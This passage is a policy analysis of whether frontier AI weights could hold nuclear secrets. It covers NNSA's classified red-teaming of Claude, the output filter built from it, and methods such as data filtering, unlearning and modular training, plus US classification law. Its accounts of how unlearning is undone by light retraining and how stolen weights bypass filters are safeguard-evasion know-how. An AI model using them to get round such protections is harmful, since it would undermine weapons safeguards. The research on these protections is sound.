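
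Open weights allow a more direct check. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues calculated the probability that various models would generate the exact wording of passages from published books, without needing to get the models to recite them. They found that Llama 3.1 70B, another of Meta's models, had memorized almost all of the first Harry Potter novel but little of most other books.

The studies used public or at least published texts, and none found weapons secrets. But the last method would suit a nuclear inspection rather well. An inspector with a secret document could calculate whether a model had memorized its wording without showing the document to the company or the model's users. The inspector would need the weights and the document on the same classified system. The government has been adding roughly this kind of computing capacity. In June, the National Nuclear Security Administration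 (NNSA 2026), which runs the Department of Energy's weapons program, announced a cloud for Secret Restricted Data, set up with Amazon Web Services. It presented the cloud as part of modernizing its computing, not as a place to inspect AI models.

Such a check would catch a leaked document in the training data. It would probably miss the same information in different words, and it could not detect whether the model could work that information out.

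### The nuclear tests of Claude

The fullest public account of a government looking for nuclear knowledge in a frontier model concerns Claude. NNSA began its top secret tests of Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. According to Axios, the pilot was to run until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers were red teaming, trying to get the model to misbehave as a hostile user would. Because the findings were sensitive, Anthropic did not publish them, so outsiders cannot tell whether Claude ever produced anything that would legally count as Restricted Data.

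NNSA could not share the secrets its staff were looking for with an uncleared company, and Anthropic could not simply hand over conversations for NNSA to sort, because it had to protect its users' data. After a year of testing, they found a way to cooperate on a safeguard. NNSA wrote a list of indicators, at a classification level it could share, that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's staff turned the list into an output filter, which labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

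To test the filter, Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated new ones like them, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the filter and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then refined the filter and repeated the process. In August 2025 it reported that the filter caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labeled 96.2 percent correctly overall.

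Those three percentages fit together only if a little over a quarter of the prompts were benign. For a test of exactly 300, the results would look roughly like this:

| Prompts | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning | 208 | 11 | 219 |
| Benign | 0 | 81 | 81 |

The filter missed about one concerning prompt in 19. The table shows no false alarms on 81 benign prompts, but the rule of three, which also applies to the 3,000 clean answers, gives an upper bound of nearly 4 percent on the false alarm rate. The test was therefore too small to support Anthropic's suggestion that the filter would leave legitimate discussions alone.

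Dangerous nuclear conversations are rare, so even a filter with a low error rate can flag far more harmless conversations than dangerous ones. If the filter screened a million conversations, ten of them dangerous, and wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the rest, it would catch nine or ten dangerous ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones. A filter with that error rate would still have more than a 90% chance of making no mistakes on a test of 81 benign prompts.

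The filter did raise false alarms when Anthropic applied it to a percentage of Claude's real traffic. After events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Another tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. Anthropic also reported that the filter caught deliberately worrying prompts that some of its own red teamers sent in routine tests, without knowing the filter was running. The company did not give error rates for real traffic.

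The filter flags conversations that look worrying, using indicators that NNSA could share with people who lack clearances. It does not show an inspector what weapons knowledge the weights contain, or check whether Claude's answers are correct or secret. It also leaves the knowledge in the weights unchanged, so a thief who had the weights could run the model without the filter.

The cooperation also depended on good relations between Anthropic and the government. In 2024 Axios questioned whether it would survive the change of administration. It did for a while, but after the dispute over military limits on Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March 2026 an NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of the technology (Salem 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications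 for NNSA*). If such cooperation ends, NNSA keeps its expertise but may lose access to the model.

### Testing without the secrets

A company that has no such arrangement can test only for public knowledge. OpenAI acknowledged this in the system card (a developer's report on its safety tests) for o3-mini, released in January 2025. OpenAI had tested the model with questions on nuclear engineering and related subjects, but wrote that its staff lacked security clearances and access to restricted weapons information, and that more serious evaluation would need the Department of Energy's involvement.

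Tests like these can show that a model is good at nuclear engineering, and a model that fails them is unlikely to be much help to a weapons designer. But a good score does not show whether the model's weights contain secrets. A strong model will answer a question about weapon design fluently, and a tester without a clearance cannot tell whether the answer is a textbook fact, an invention or a secret. Someone with a clearance might know, but could not confirm to the company that an answer is right without giving the secret away.

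Anthropic's arrangement with NNSA was subject to the same limit. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the company wrote that it ran no nuclear evaluations of its own and that NNSA shared only high-level metrics and guidance. Much of the relevant science for chemical and biological weapons is public, so Anthropic can publish its own judgment of a model's abilities there. It treats Claude Opus 5.5, for example, as able to help with known weapons but not with novel ones. The people who can judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons work for the government, and those who decide whether to release the model may never learn which answers were worrying.

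## Can the weapons knowledge be removed and the rest kept?

If testers found weapons knowledge in a commercial model, the company might be able to remove it and keep selling the rest, so the government would not have to choose between ignoring the knowledge and classifying the whole file. Laboratories can often do something similar with a weapons code because programmers wrote it in separate parts. An ordinary model has no such parts, although researchers have begun to train models that store most of their knowledge of a chosen subject in one place.

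### How to split a code

In a large simulation program, one routine might calculate how heat spreads, another might look up a metal's density in a data file, and a third might read a description of the object from an input file. The routines pass results in fixed formats. If one part is secret, the laboratory can withhold it, and recipients can often replace it with an unclassified substitute.

The easiest parts to separate are the program and its input. A transport code such as MCNP calculates how radiation passes through whatever object the user describes. A hospital physicist describes a patient and a treatment machine, while a weapons designer describes a warhead, so only the warhead file needs protection. Data files can also be separated. If a laboratory replaced a secret table of material properties with a published one, the program would still run, though less accurately in extreme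 conditions. Removing a routine takes more work, but a programmer can search for every line that uses it.

A reviewer can then check whether the secret table is still in the package. Once it has been removed, nobody can get it back by running the program.

Weapons knowledge is hard to remove cleanly from an integrated weapons code. Programmers tuned adjustable numbers in the code to match nuclear tests, and a number in one routine may compensate for an approximation in another, so a test can influence the whole program. The laboratory could reset every tuned number only if someone could still list them all. The Narath group also thought that certain combinations of methods needed protection, and a laboratory cannot withhold a combination the way it withholds a file. Such codes may therefore have to stay secret as a whole.

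### Could only some of the weights be secret?

If only the weights that hold nuclear information were born secret, as Zhang and Henderson suggest might be the case, the government could restrict a small part of the file and leave the rest to the company. For that to work, four things would have to be true of the model:

- Someone can identify the weights that hold the nuclear information.
- Those weights do little else, so the model still works without them.
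- The remaining weights cannot produce the information, either from leftover traces or by inference.
- Nobody can cheaply restore it with further training.

A model trained in the usual way does not meet even the first two conditions. Many neurons contribute to a single fact, as Shone and Dunlap found, and one neuron can contribute to several unrelated facts. Some of the weights that help with a nuclear answer would therefore also help with chemistry, grammar and arithmetic.

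The *Progressive* case shows why the inference condition is difficult. The government accepted that the science in Howard Morland's article was public, but argued that the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". If a secret is a combination of public facts, there may be no weights that store it.

Developers have tried to get closer to these conditions by leaving material out of the training data, altering the finished model, and controlling which weights learn from which text.

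### Data filtering

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They had a language model pull key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program then searched the training data for those terms. The strictest version discarded every document that contained two or more of them, which removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used a second program in the final phase to reread the flagged documents and keep the ones that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

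The team trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the filter, and compared them on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy test, or WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge without being dangerous themselves. Guessing should score 25 percent, but always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the biology questions. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version that did not show the model the list of choices. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version. The team saw no loss of ability outside biology.

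They then retrained the filtered models on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps of training and 305 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. That was more than ten times as long as the best safeguards that developers add after training. But 305 million tokens is less than 0.1 percent of the 550 billion that the models originally learned from, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect getting good training material to be harder than running more steps, since WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce.

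The filtered models still did well when the user supplied a summary of a paper that contained the answer, because they could read and reason about science. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, has since warned that companies may be treating filtering as a robust solution, and predicted that even aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

Anthropic's experiment is closer to the present subject because its filter also covered nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, had a small language model score each training document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They discarded documents above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. Its score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Since guessing gives 25 percent, the filter removed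 a third of what the model knew beyond guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

The model showed no significant loss in prose, programming, mathematics or general knowledge, or in harmless chemistry and biology, where the researchers most expected damage. But the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points better than guessing, so it had little dangerous knowledge to lose. The team left the effect of retraining for future work. WMDP covers biology, chemistry and computer security, so it does not measure how much nuclear knowledge the filter removed.

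Results from 2026 suggest that filtering works better in larger models. *Deep Ignorance* discarded whole documents, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filtered out individual tokens. This removed medical knowledge while keeping biology, and the effect grew with model size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trend in models trained on protein sequences. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting viral proteins without damaging performance elsewhere, and larger models tended to lose more of this ability.

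OpenAI said it had filtered harmful content, especially on biosecurity, from the training data of its open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, complained to the magazine that AI companies reveal very little about how they filter their data.

Filtering the training data can't remove weapons knowledge from a model that has already been trained. If the government found such knowledge in a finished frontier model, the developer would have to filter the data and train a new one.

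### Unlearning

Developers can apply unlearning to a finished model, which costs far less than training a new one. They train the model further so that it handles text on the unwanted subject badly, while a second training goal discourages changes in how it handles ordinary text. One common method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity toward a random pattern when it processes text about the unwanted subject.

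Unlearning can work well in the short term. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine unlearning methods on three recent open-weight models in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. On the Chinese model Qwen3.5, a method called RMU cut the score on WMDP's biology questions from 83.2 to 44.1 percent and left the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, at 82.4 percent. Several other methods ruined the model's general ability.

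The researchers then trained the altered model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction-following data, with the life-science material taken out, and its biology score climbed back to 78.3 percent. Since the model had hardly any biology to learn from, most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that existing methods mostly obscure knowledge without removing it. This matters for the legal question because if the original weights contained Restricted Data, weights that regain it after a little unrelated training presumably still do.

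Newer methods are more durable. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that a standard method lowered a 7-billion-weight model's score on the biology questions to 26 percent, about the level of guessing. After retraining on 60 samples of the forgotten material, the model scored 63 percent. With the paper's addition to the method, it scored only 36 percent after retraining. That is a large improvement, though 60 samples is a very small amount of retraining.

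Suppression lasts longest when it is done during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and interrupted normal training with steps that pushed the model away from medical text. A model with a billion weights trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Stronger suppression made the model somewhat worse at predicting other text, though this trade-off improved as models got larger.

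### Confining knowledge to part of the network

A third approach lets the model learn the dangerous subject, but only in weights that the developer can later delete. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the basic technique, a way to control which weights each piece of training text can change.

One reason to want to remove weapons knowledge from a trained model is that filters on training data make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the program that reread documents for *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98 percent of the hazardous ones, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A stricter standard for flagging would spare more harmless documents but also let more hazardous ones through.

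Shilov and colleagues call their version selective gradient masking. They trained a model of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, in which biology articles made up 3.7 percent of the text, and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. On biology articles, the model used all its weights to predict the text, but training changed only the reserved ones. On a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model would learn to work without them. They trained the whole model normally on the remaining articles. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

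The method works surprisingly well on unlabeled dangerous material. Once the reserved weights begin to specialize, most of the learning from similar unlabeled text also happens in them. In a smaller experiment, the researchers tried to confine Spanish to the reserved part of a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish unlabeled. The rest of the model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabeled Spanish, but learned only about as much as an ordinary model would from one million.

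The cost was about 5 or 6 percent more computing for the same general ability. To test durability, the researchers retrained each version of the Wikipedia model until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model:

| Method | Training steps to recover | Biology text needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 50 | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million tokens |
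| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million tokens |

The original training data held roughly 137 million tokens of biology. Recovering the subject took about two-thirds that much biology text after masking, and about a tenth after unlearning. The researchers measured only how well the model predicted text, because it was tiny by current standards and too small to answer test questions usefully.

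*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds small removable modules to every layer, one for each sensitive subject. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. The nuclear material was about 40 million tokens of open papers from the Department of Energy's public research repository and from arXiv, a site where scientists post their work. The main model had 800 million weights and learned from 16 billion tokens of general text.

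Roland and colleagues scored each method by how far through training an ordinary model would have to be to predict a subject's text equally well. A score of 1 means as good as the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 means as good as that model halfway through training. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, and general ability stayed close to the ordinary model's. When the researchers retrained each model on half a million tokens from a deleted subject, GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering, but unlearning was mostly undone. They expect more retraining to recover part of the knowledge even from a filtered model.

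GRAM had a clear advantage when half the training data had no labels. It scored 0.60 on the deleted subjects, against 0.85 for filtering, where a lower score means better removal. That is still far from zero, but a model that has never read a physics paper can predict much of one, because most of the words are ordinary English or general science. In one nuclear physics sentence the researchers examined, deleting the module mainly hurt the prediction of specialist terms such as "fission" and "scission".

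Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. On deleted subjects, the larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size, but the researchers add in their summary that larger models were still better at those subjects in absolute terms. An official deciding whether a model contains secrets would care about the absolute level. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that the company has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

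GRAM and selective gradient masking must both be used from the start of training. Jin and colleagues tried to get a similar result with finished models. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, the "experts", and a router picks a few of them for each token. They added eight new experts to every layer, then let biology text change only the new experts and general text change only the old ones. After they deleted the new experts and did a light round of unlearning to clean up, a version of Qwen3.5 scored 32.4 percent on the biology questions, down from 83.2. Putting the deleted experts back raised the score to 80.8.

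The general score fell from 82.4 to 77.2. Across the three models, biology and health made up 15 percent of the general questions but accounted for 57 to 75 percent of the loss, so most of the damage was to subjects closely related to the one removed. The biology score was only 42.8 percent after the same 250 million tokens of ordinary training that had restored most of the knowledge in the RMU version.

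That last comparison makes the method look better than it is. The researchers put the new experts back before the additional training and deleted them again afterward, which removed most of the biology the model had relearned. This shows that a developer could keep improving its own model without bringing the knowledge back, but not how the public version would hold up if an outsider retrained it.

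### From biology to nuclear physics

None of these methods is specific to biology. A filter can recognize nuclear papers by their vocabulary, and GRAM included a nuclear module. Nuclear secrets should be easier to deal with in one respect, because the training data should contain fewer of them. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology is in published papers, but the government has kept most of the sensitive details of warhead design off the public web. Someone who wanted to put real secrets back into a model would also need to have them already, and so would have less use for the model.

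For the same reason, filtering the training data does less to protect secrets, the knowledge that matters most to the law. If a secret was never in the data, there is no document to discard. The model could still work the secret out from physics, mathematics and engineering that nobody wants to remove.

The nuclear test of GRAM does not settle whether weapons physics can be removed while the rest of nuclear physics is kept, because its researchers removed open nuclear physics as a whole, including what a reactor engineer would want to keep. Companies would also find it hard to measure whether they had removed only the weapons physics. Amazon's *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) assesses the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its test of hazardous knowledge has 1,273 biology questions, 408 chemistry questions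 and no nuclear questions. A proper nuclear test would be secret. The best examples for training a filter would be secret too, although the indicators that NNSA shared with Anthropic for its output filter suggest that officials can describe the subject in terms an uncleared company may use.

Subjects that share concepts are hard to separate, which researchers call entanglement. Reactor engineers calculate how neutrons travel through fuel and shielding. Medical physicists calculate how much energy radiation deposits in a tumor and in the tissue around it. Astrophysicists study how nuclei fuse and how radiation escapes from hot, dense matter inside stars. Weapons scientists need versions of all these ideas, which is why one transport code can serve many professions. A language model trained on textbooks about reactors, cancer treatment and stars will learn these ideas and need not store a separate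 copy for weapons.

If a developer filters everything that touches on these ideas out of the training data, the model becomes much less useful to hospitals, power companies and universities. If the developer discards only documents that discuss weapons, the ideas remain, and a capable model may connect them.

The Wikipedia experiment included a harmless version of this choice. The narrow filter removed only biology articles, while the wide one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The wide filter left the model knowing less biology, but also made it worse at the neighboring subjects. Selective gradient masking did better than either filter. It removed more biology than the wide filter and did less damage to the neighboring subjects. The same might be true of nuclear physics. But separating subjects better does not prevent a model from drawing conclusions across them.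 Anthropic acknowledges that some abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method could separate them cleanly.

People have made such connections using only public information. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper this way, and the government classified his work, according to Zhang and Henderson. To stop a model from doing what Phillips did, a developer might have to remove much of what a physics degree teaches.

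### Does the separation have to be perfect?

The government does not require perfect separation for codes. It lets outsiders use MCNP and HYDRA, although a weapons designer would probably find either useful. Officials could judge a model the same way. If filtering or masking reduced its help with weapons to what a good library offers, there would be little reason to restrict the rest.

Removing enough weapons knowledge to stop an amateur might not stop a state. The developers of *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open-weight model, left nuclear weapons out of their tests for weapons that someone might build at home, because obtaining the components, assembling them and preparing the weapon for delivery are so difficult. They added that such tests do matter for frontier models. A government with its own supply of plutonium has already overcome the first of those difficulties, and a lack of design knowledge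 may be what holds it back.

A "good enough" standard is also hard to reconcile with the Atomic Energy Act, whose definition of Restricted Data sets no minimum amount. A model that has lost nine-tenths of its weapons secrets still holds Restricted Data. To use such a standard, officials would have to write guidance on how much weapons knowledge could remain in a model's weights, as they have done for codes and material data.

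Developers could also leave sensitive knowledge out of the general model and add it only to a restricted version. Roland and colleagues tested this by training a base model on filtered data and then fitting it with a small add-on for each subject. This worked about as well as training a separate model for each purpose, although performance generally got worse when they switched on several add-ons at once. GRAM modules combined better. With either method, a company could release the base model to everyone and give the nuclear module only to users with permission. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called removable modules a promising way to make open-weight models safer, according to *GRAM momentum edition*, a newsletter from AE Studio, which developed GRAM.

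This would come close to splitting a code. If the government trained a module on classified data, the module would be the secret file and the base model could remain an ordinary commercial product. But the secrets would then be in a much smaller file. Each module in the 800-million-weight GRAM model had about 49 million weights, or 6 percent as many as the model it was attached to. RAND thought that the size of frontier weights would make theft easier to notice, and much of that protection would be lost with a file as small as a module. If the base model were open-weight, a thief would need to steal only the module.

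*Deep Ignorance* mentions a way to keep the secrets out of the weights altogether. Filtered models can use information supplied with a question, so a company could keep sensitive material in a database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. The database would be like the warhead file for a transport code. Its contents and the model's answers could be secret while the weights stayed public. Officials could also read the database item by item, which they cannot do with the weights.

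## Can the government classify what a private company made?

If nobody can reliably separate weapons knowledge from the rest of a model, officials might want to classify all of the weights, as they do with an integrated weapons code. The government would then be classifying something it did not make, pay for or own.

The government owns Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia and hires contractors to run them. The programmers who write weapons codes therefore work for the contractors rather than the federal government, and until 2006 those at Los Alamos worked for the University of California. The contract puts their work under government control. Congress pays for the work, officials set its goals, and the staff accept clearances and secrecy rules as conditions of the job. A frontier AI company, by contrast, raises money from investors, decides for itself what to train, and hires people who mostly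 have no clearance, many of them foreign nationals.

Under American law, a presidential order governs most secrets, while the Atomic Energy Act governs nuclear secrets. The difference matters a great deal to a private company.

### The presidential order

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows an official to classify information only if four conditions all hold:

1. The official has the authority to classify.
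2. The information passes an ownership test, meaning that it is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" federal authorities.
3. The information belongs to one of the order's listed categories, which include weapons of mass destruction and technology related to national security.
4. The official determines that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security.

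A frontier model that could help someone build a weapon might well meet the third and fourth conditions. But weights that a company trained for its own customers fail the second, because the government doesn't own them and the company didn't produce them for the government.

Regulating who could have the weights would not put them under the government's control as the order defines it, because control means the originating agency's power to regulate access to information. No agency originated a commercial model. The Pentagon can classify what it does with its copy of a model, but putting the copy on a secret network does not make the Pentagon the originator. If a company trained a model further under a government contract, the new weights would qualify, since the company would have produced them for the government.

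The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, ran into the same limit in the late 1970s. Quist (2002), in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, explains that the commission wanted to protect the security plans of private nuclear plants but could not classify them under the executive order of the time, because they were not part of a government program. So it went to Congress, which in 1980 created a separate category called Safeguards Information.

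Congress let the commission withhold information if disclosing it "could reasonably be expected" to cause harm. Legislators thought that a "could have" standard would let the commission withhold information without showing even a slight probability of harm, and that "is likely to" would require a better than even chance. If the government wanted to keep commercial weights secret for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons, this law would be a closer precedent than weapons codes, because Congress wrote it to cover specific private information.

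### Nuclear information from private hands

The Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data, in Section 11(y), covers "all data" on the listed nuclear subjects and does not mention who produced or owns the data. Quist points out that a private person could therefore create Restricted Data and then not be allowed to have it because they lack a clearance or a need to know. The Act forbids communicating such data to people who are not authorized to receive it, but it does not forbid generating it.

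This reach had little practical effect when Congress wrote the first version of the Act in 1946, because nearly all atomic research took place in government facilities. The 1954 Act opened nuclear power to industry, and in 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission began giving companies permits to see Restricted Data for civilian business. After that, private companies could produce nuclear secrets of their own.

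Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify such secrets, and the Code of Federal Regulations does not let either of them delegate the decision. The department must then publish a notice, which need not give any details and must protect both national security and the interests of the private party. Even a notice without details could do harm if it concerned a model, because announcing that the department had classified the weights of a well-known product would tell thieves which file to steal.

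New information becomes Restricted Data under these rules only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". In making this judgment, the department's classification director must weigh seven considerations, including whether the information is already widely known, whether it would help a hostile country or terrorists get a nuclear weapon, and whether publishing it would benefit the public, for example through economic growth. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director must not classify the information. The rules do not specify whether the Secretary must weigh the same considerations for private information, but it would be odd if a company got less protection than a laboratory.

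Whether the test is met depends on what counts as "the information". If it is a single fact about warhead design that a model can recite, the test is easy to meet, because almost nobody outside the weapons program benefits from that fact. If it is the entire set of weights, officials have to consider all the model's other uses. They would also need more than a suspicion that the weights contain something secret, and the problems with testing may leave them without stronger evidence.

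Officials could try to avoid this difficulty with a rule on compilation, under which a large number of unclassified items can become secret together if their "selection, arrangement, or completeness" adds enough value. A model trained on the world's physics papers is arguably such a collection. But when officials classify a document by compilation, they never mark its individual parts as secret or not secret, so the whole file would be restricted. The rule also seems intended for documents that people have compiled, where an official can see what was selected.

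The regulations also forbid officials from classifying information to restrain competition or prevent embarrassment. If the government classified one company's weights while a rival's similar model stayed on sale, the company would surely cite this rule.

These procedures are in unresolved tension with the Act. If Restricted Data is secret from its creation, no official has to decide anything, and the Secretary's signature only confirms that it is secret. Quist doubts that the Act gives officials the discretion the regulations assume. A company could assume, based on the regulations, that its weights were not secret until the Secretary said so. A prosecutor could reply that a regulation cannot change the statute, but a court would probably hesitate to punish someone for releasing information that no official had yet identified as secret.

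### What the company would have to know

The Act's main criminal provision, section 224, covers anyone who communicates information "involving or incorporating Restricted Data". That wording would fit model weights that contain such data. The maximum sentence is life in prison for someone who intends to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, and ten years for someone who only has "reason to believe" that the data will be used to do so.

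An AI company that sells a chatbot doesn't intend to injure the country, so its risk lies in the second level. Zhang and Henderson think the government could quite easily show that the company had reason to believe its model would be used against the United States, particularly if the company had already warned in public that its models might help people make nuclear weapons. They cite such warnings from Anthropic. However, LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum on what the government could do about AI without new laws, suggests that the government might struggle to prove this before any harm had occurred.

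Both could be right about different companies. If government testers have told a company that its model's answers are alarming, and it releases the weights anyway, it would struggle to plead ignorance. A company that never had its model tested would have a better defense. The provision therefore gives companies a reason to avoid testing, the opposite of what the government wanted from its work with Anthropic.

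The intent requirement protects ordinary work inside a company. An engineer who gives a colleague access to the weights has no reason to think the colleague will injure the United States. But section 227 of the Act, which carries only a fine, has no such requirement. It applies to federal employees, contractors and licensees who know or have reason to believe that information is Restricted Data and knowingly pass it to someone not authorized to receive it. Most leading AI companies now have federal contracts, so this lesser offense may be the more realistic risk for them.

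The government would not need a conviction to stop a release. The Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction against anyone "about to" violate the Act. Zhang and Henderson add that the Secretary of Energy could subpoena a developer to evaluate a model's outputs.

### Three cases of private nuclear research

Quist's history contains at least three cases in which nuclear secrecy dealt with privately originated work, so the private origin of frontier models is not unprecedented.

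The first concerns gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate the kind needed for reactor fuel and, at higher concentrations, for bombs. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission gave four companies permits to do private research on them. It later asked all four to stop, and they did. The permits had given the companies access to government secrets, but Quist records no payment to them for giving up the work.

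Like AI companies, the centrifuge companies were spending their own money on a technology with both civilian and military uses. But they had entered a field that was already secret, on the commission's terms. The government owned every enrichment plant in the country, and the companies had no customers to lose. An AI company that trains on public text and sells to the public has never accepted such terms, even if some of its staff hold clearances.

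Quist next describes, without naming it, a private company that investigated controlled fusion in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The description fits KMS Fusion of Ann Arbor, Michigan, which the entrepreneur Keeve Siegel set up to develop laser fusion power. Its leading physicist, Keith Brueckner, had been a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission, so it was hard to say which ideas were the company's own. The commission's 1970 secrecy rule on laser compression also covered the company's calculations. After long negotiations, the commission let KMS continue at the company's own expense, under the government's secrecy rules. In 1974 KMS reported the first fusion neutrons from laser-compressed fuel. It never sold any power and came to depend on government contracts.

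KMS looks more like an AI company than the centrifuge firms do. Investors funded it, it competed with government laboratories, and its founder expected a huge commercial market. The government let KMS continue and did not buy it out, but required it to operate like a weapons contractor without a contractor's pay.

The most recent case is SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. The Australian company Silex Systems developed it in the 1990s with money from the American enrichment company USEC. On June 26, 2001, the Secretary of Energy determined that certain privately generated information about the process was Restricted Data. This was the first use of the regulation on private information. Silex kept its technology and could still license it to companies that accepted the secrecy rules, as it did with General Electric in 2006.

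SILEX is the best precedent for classifying a commercial product, and it shows that the department has not always treated nuclear information as secret from creation. Under a policy from 1967 and 1972, scientists could work openly on new ways of separating isotopes until the research showed "reasonable potential for the separation of practical quantities of special nuclear material", at which point it had to become secret. A similar rule for AI would leave a model unclassified until tests showed that it could give serious help with a weapon.

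The business also survived secrecy, because an enrichment plant's customers buy uranium and never need to see the machines. AI companies similarly keep the weights and sell access to the model's answers. But uranium fuel does not reveal how the plant made it, whereas a model's answers might contain the secret that made the weights sensitive. A small, cleared staff can work with the SILEX process, but an AI company would have to clear or replace the engineers who train and run its main product, and some of its foreign researchers could not get access at all.

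These cases show that nuclear secrecy has covered privately developed technology before. They offer much less support for classifying a frontier model, because all three technologies were narrow and none was on sale to the public when the government restricted it. None of the companies went to court, so no judge decided whether the government had the power to impose the restrictions.

### The hydrogen bomb article

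A magazine was the only private party to fight over Restricted Data in court. Others had complied with the government. In 1950 another magazine, *Scientific American*, removed several sentences from physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb at the commission's request, and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, refused to do the same with Howard Morland's article, "The H-Bomb Secret". Morland, who had interviewed Department of Energy employees among others, wanted to show that secrecy protected very little. The government asked a federal court to stop publication. It argued that Morland's combination of public facts was itself Restricted Data, and that the magazine had reason to believe the article would help a foreign country.

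Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March 1979. Courts almost never let the government block a publication in advance, which lawyers call a prior restraint. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case because the papers were historical and no statute authorized an injunction against them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act authorized one here. He also reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe its First Amendment rights, but wrongly ruling against the government might contribute to nuclear war.

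According to Zhang and Henderson, Warren hardly examined what the editors believed. Once he accepted that the article could injure the country, he assumed they had reason to believe it could. A court that followed him could make the same assumption about the makers of a model.

The magazine appealed, but no higher court ruled on the case. In September 1979 the *Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter with essentially the same information. The government dropped the suit, the court lifted the injunction, and *The Progressive* published the article that November.

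Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal risks of restricting AI, note that the ruling binds no other court and that it is unclear whether the Supreme Court would have upheld it. Still, the ruling shows that a judge can accept the government's theory when private people combine public facts, and a commercial model would most likely arrive at a secret in the same way.

Warren could read the article, though, and officials could identify the passages that worried them and offer to help rewrite them. With weights, the government would have to rely on the model's answers. It could show a judge in private that the model had revealed a secret, but not how much of the file the secret accounted for, and the company would have no passage to delete.

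### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment limits laws that restrict speech, so a company would probably argue that its weights are speech. Mark and Scher expect this argument to fail. They rely partly on the encryption cases of the 1990s, in which a federal appeals court treated code differently depending on whether people read it or only machines use it. Engineers discuss, publish and teach training algorithms, so the Constitution likely protects those, but nobody communicates by exchanging trillions of parameters. LawAI similarly argues that weights are functional because they tell a computer what to do and no human can read them.

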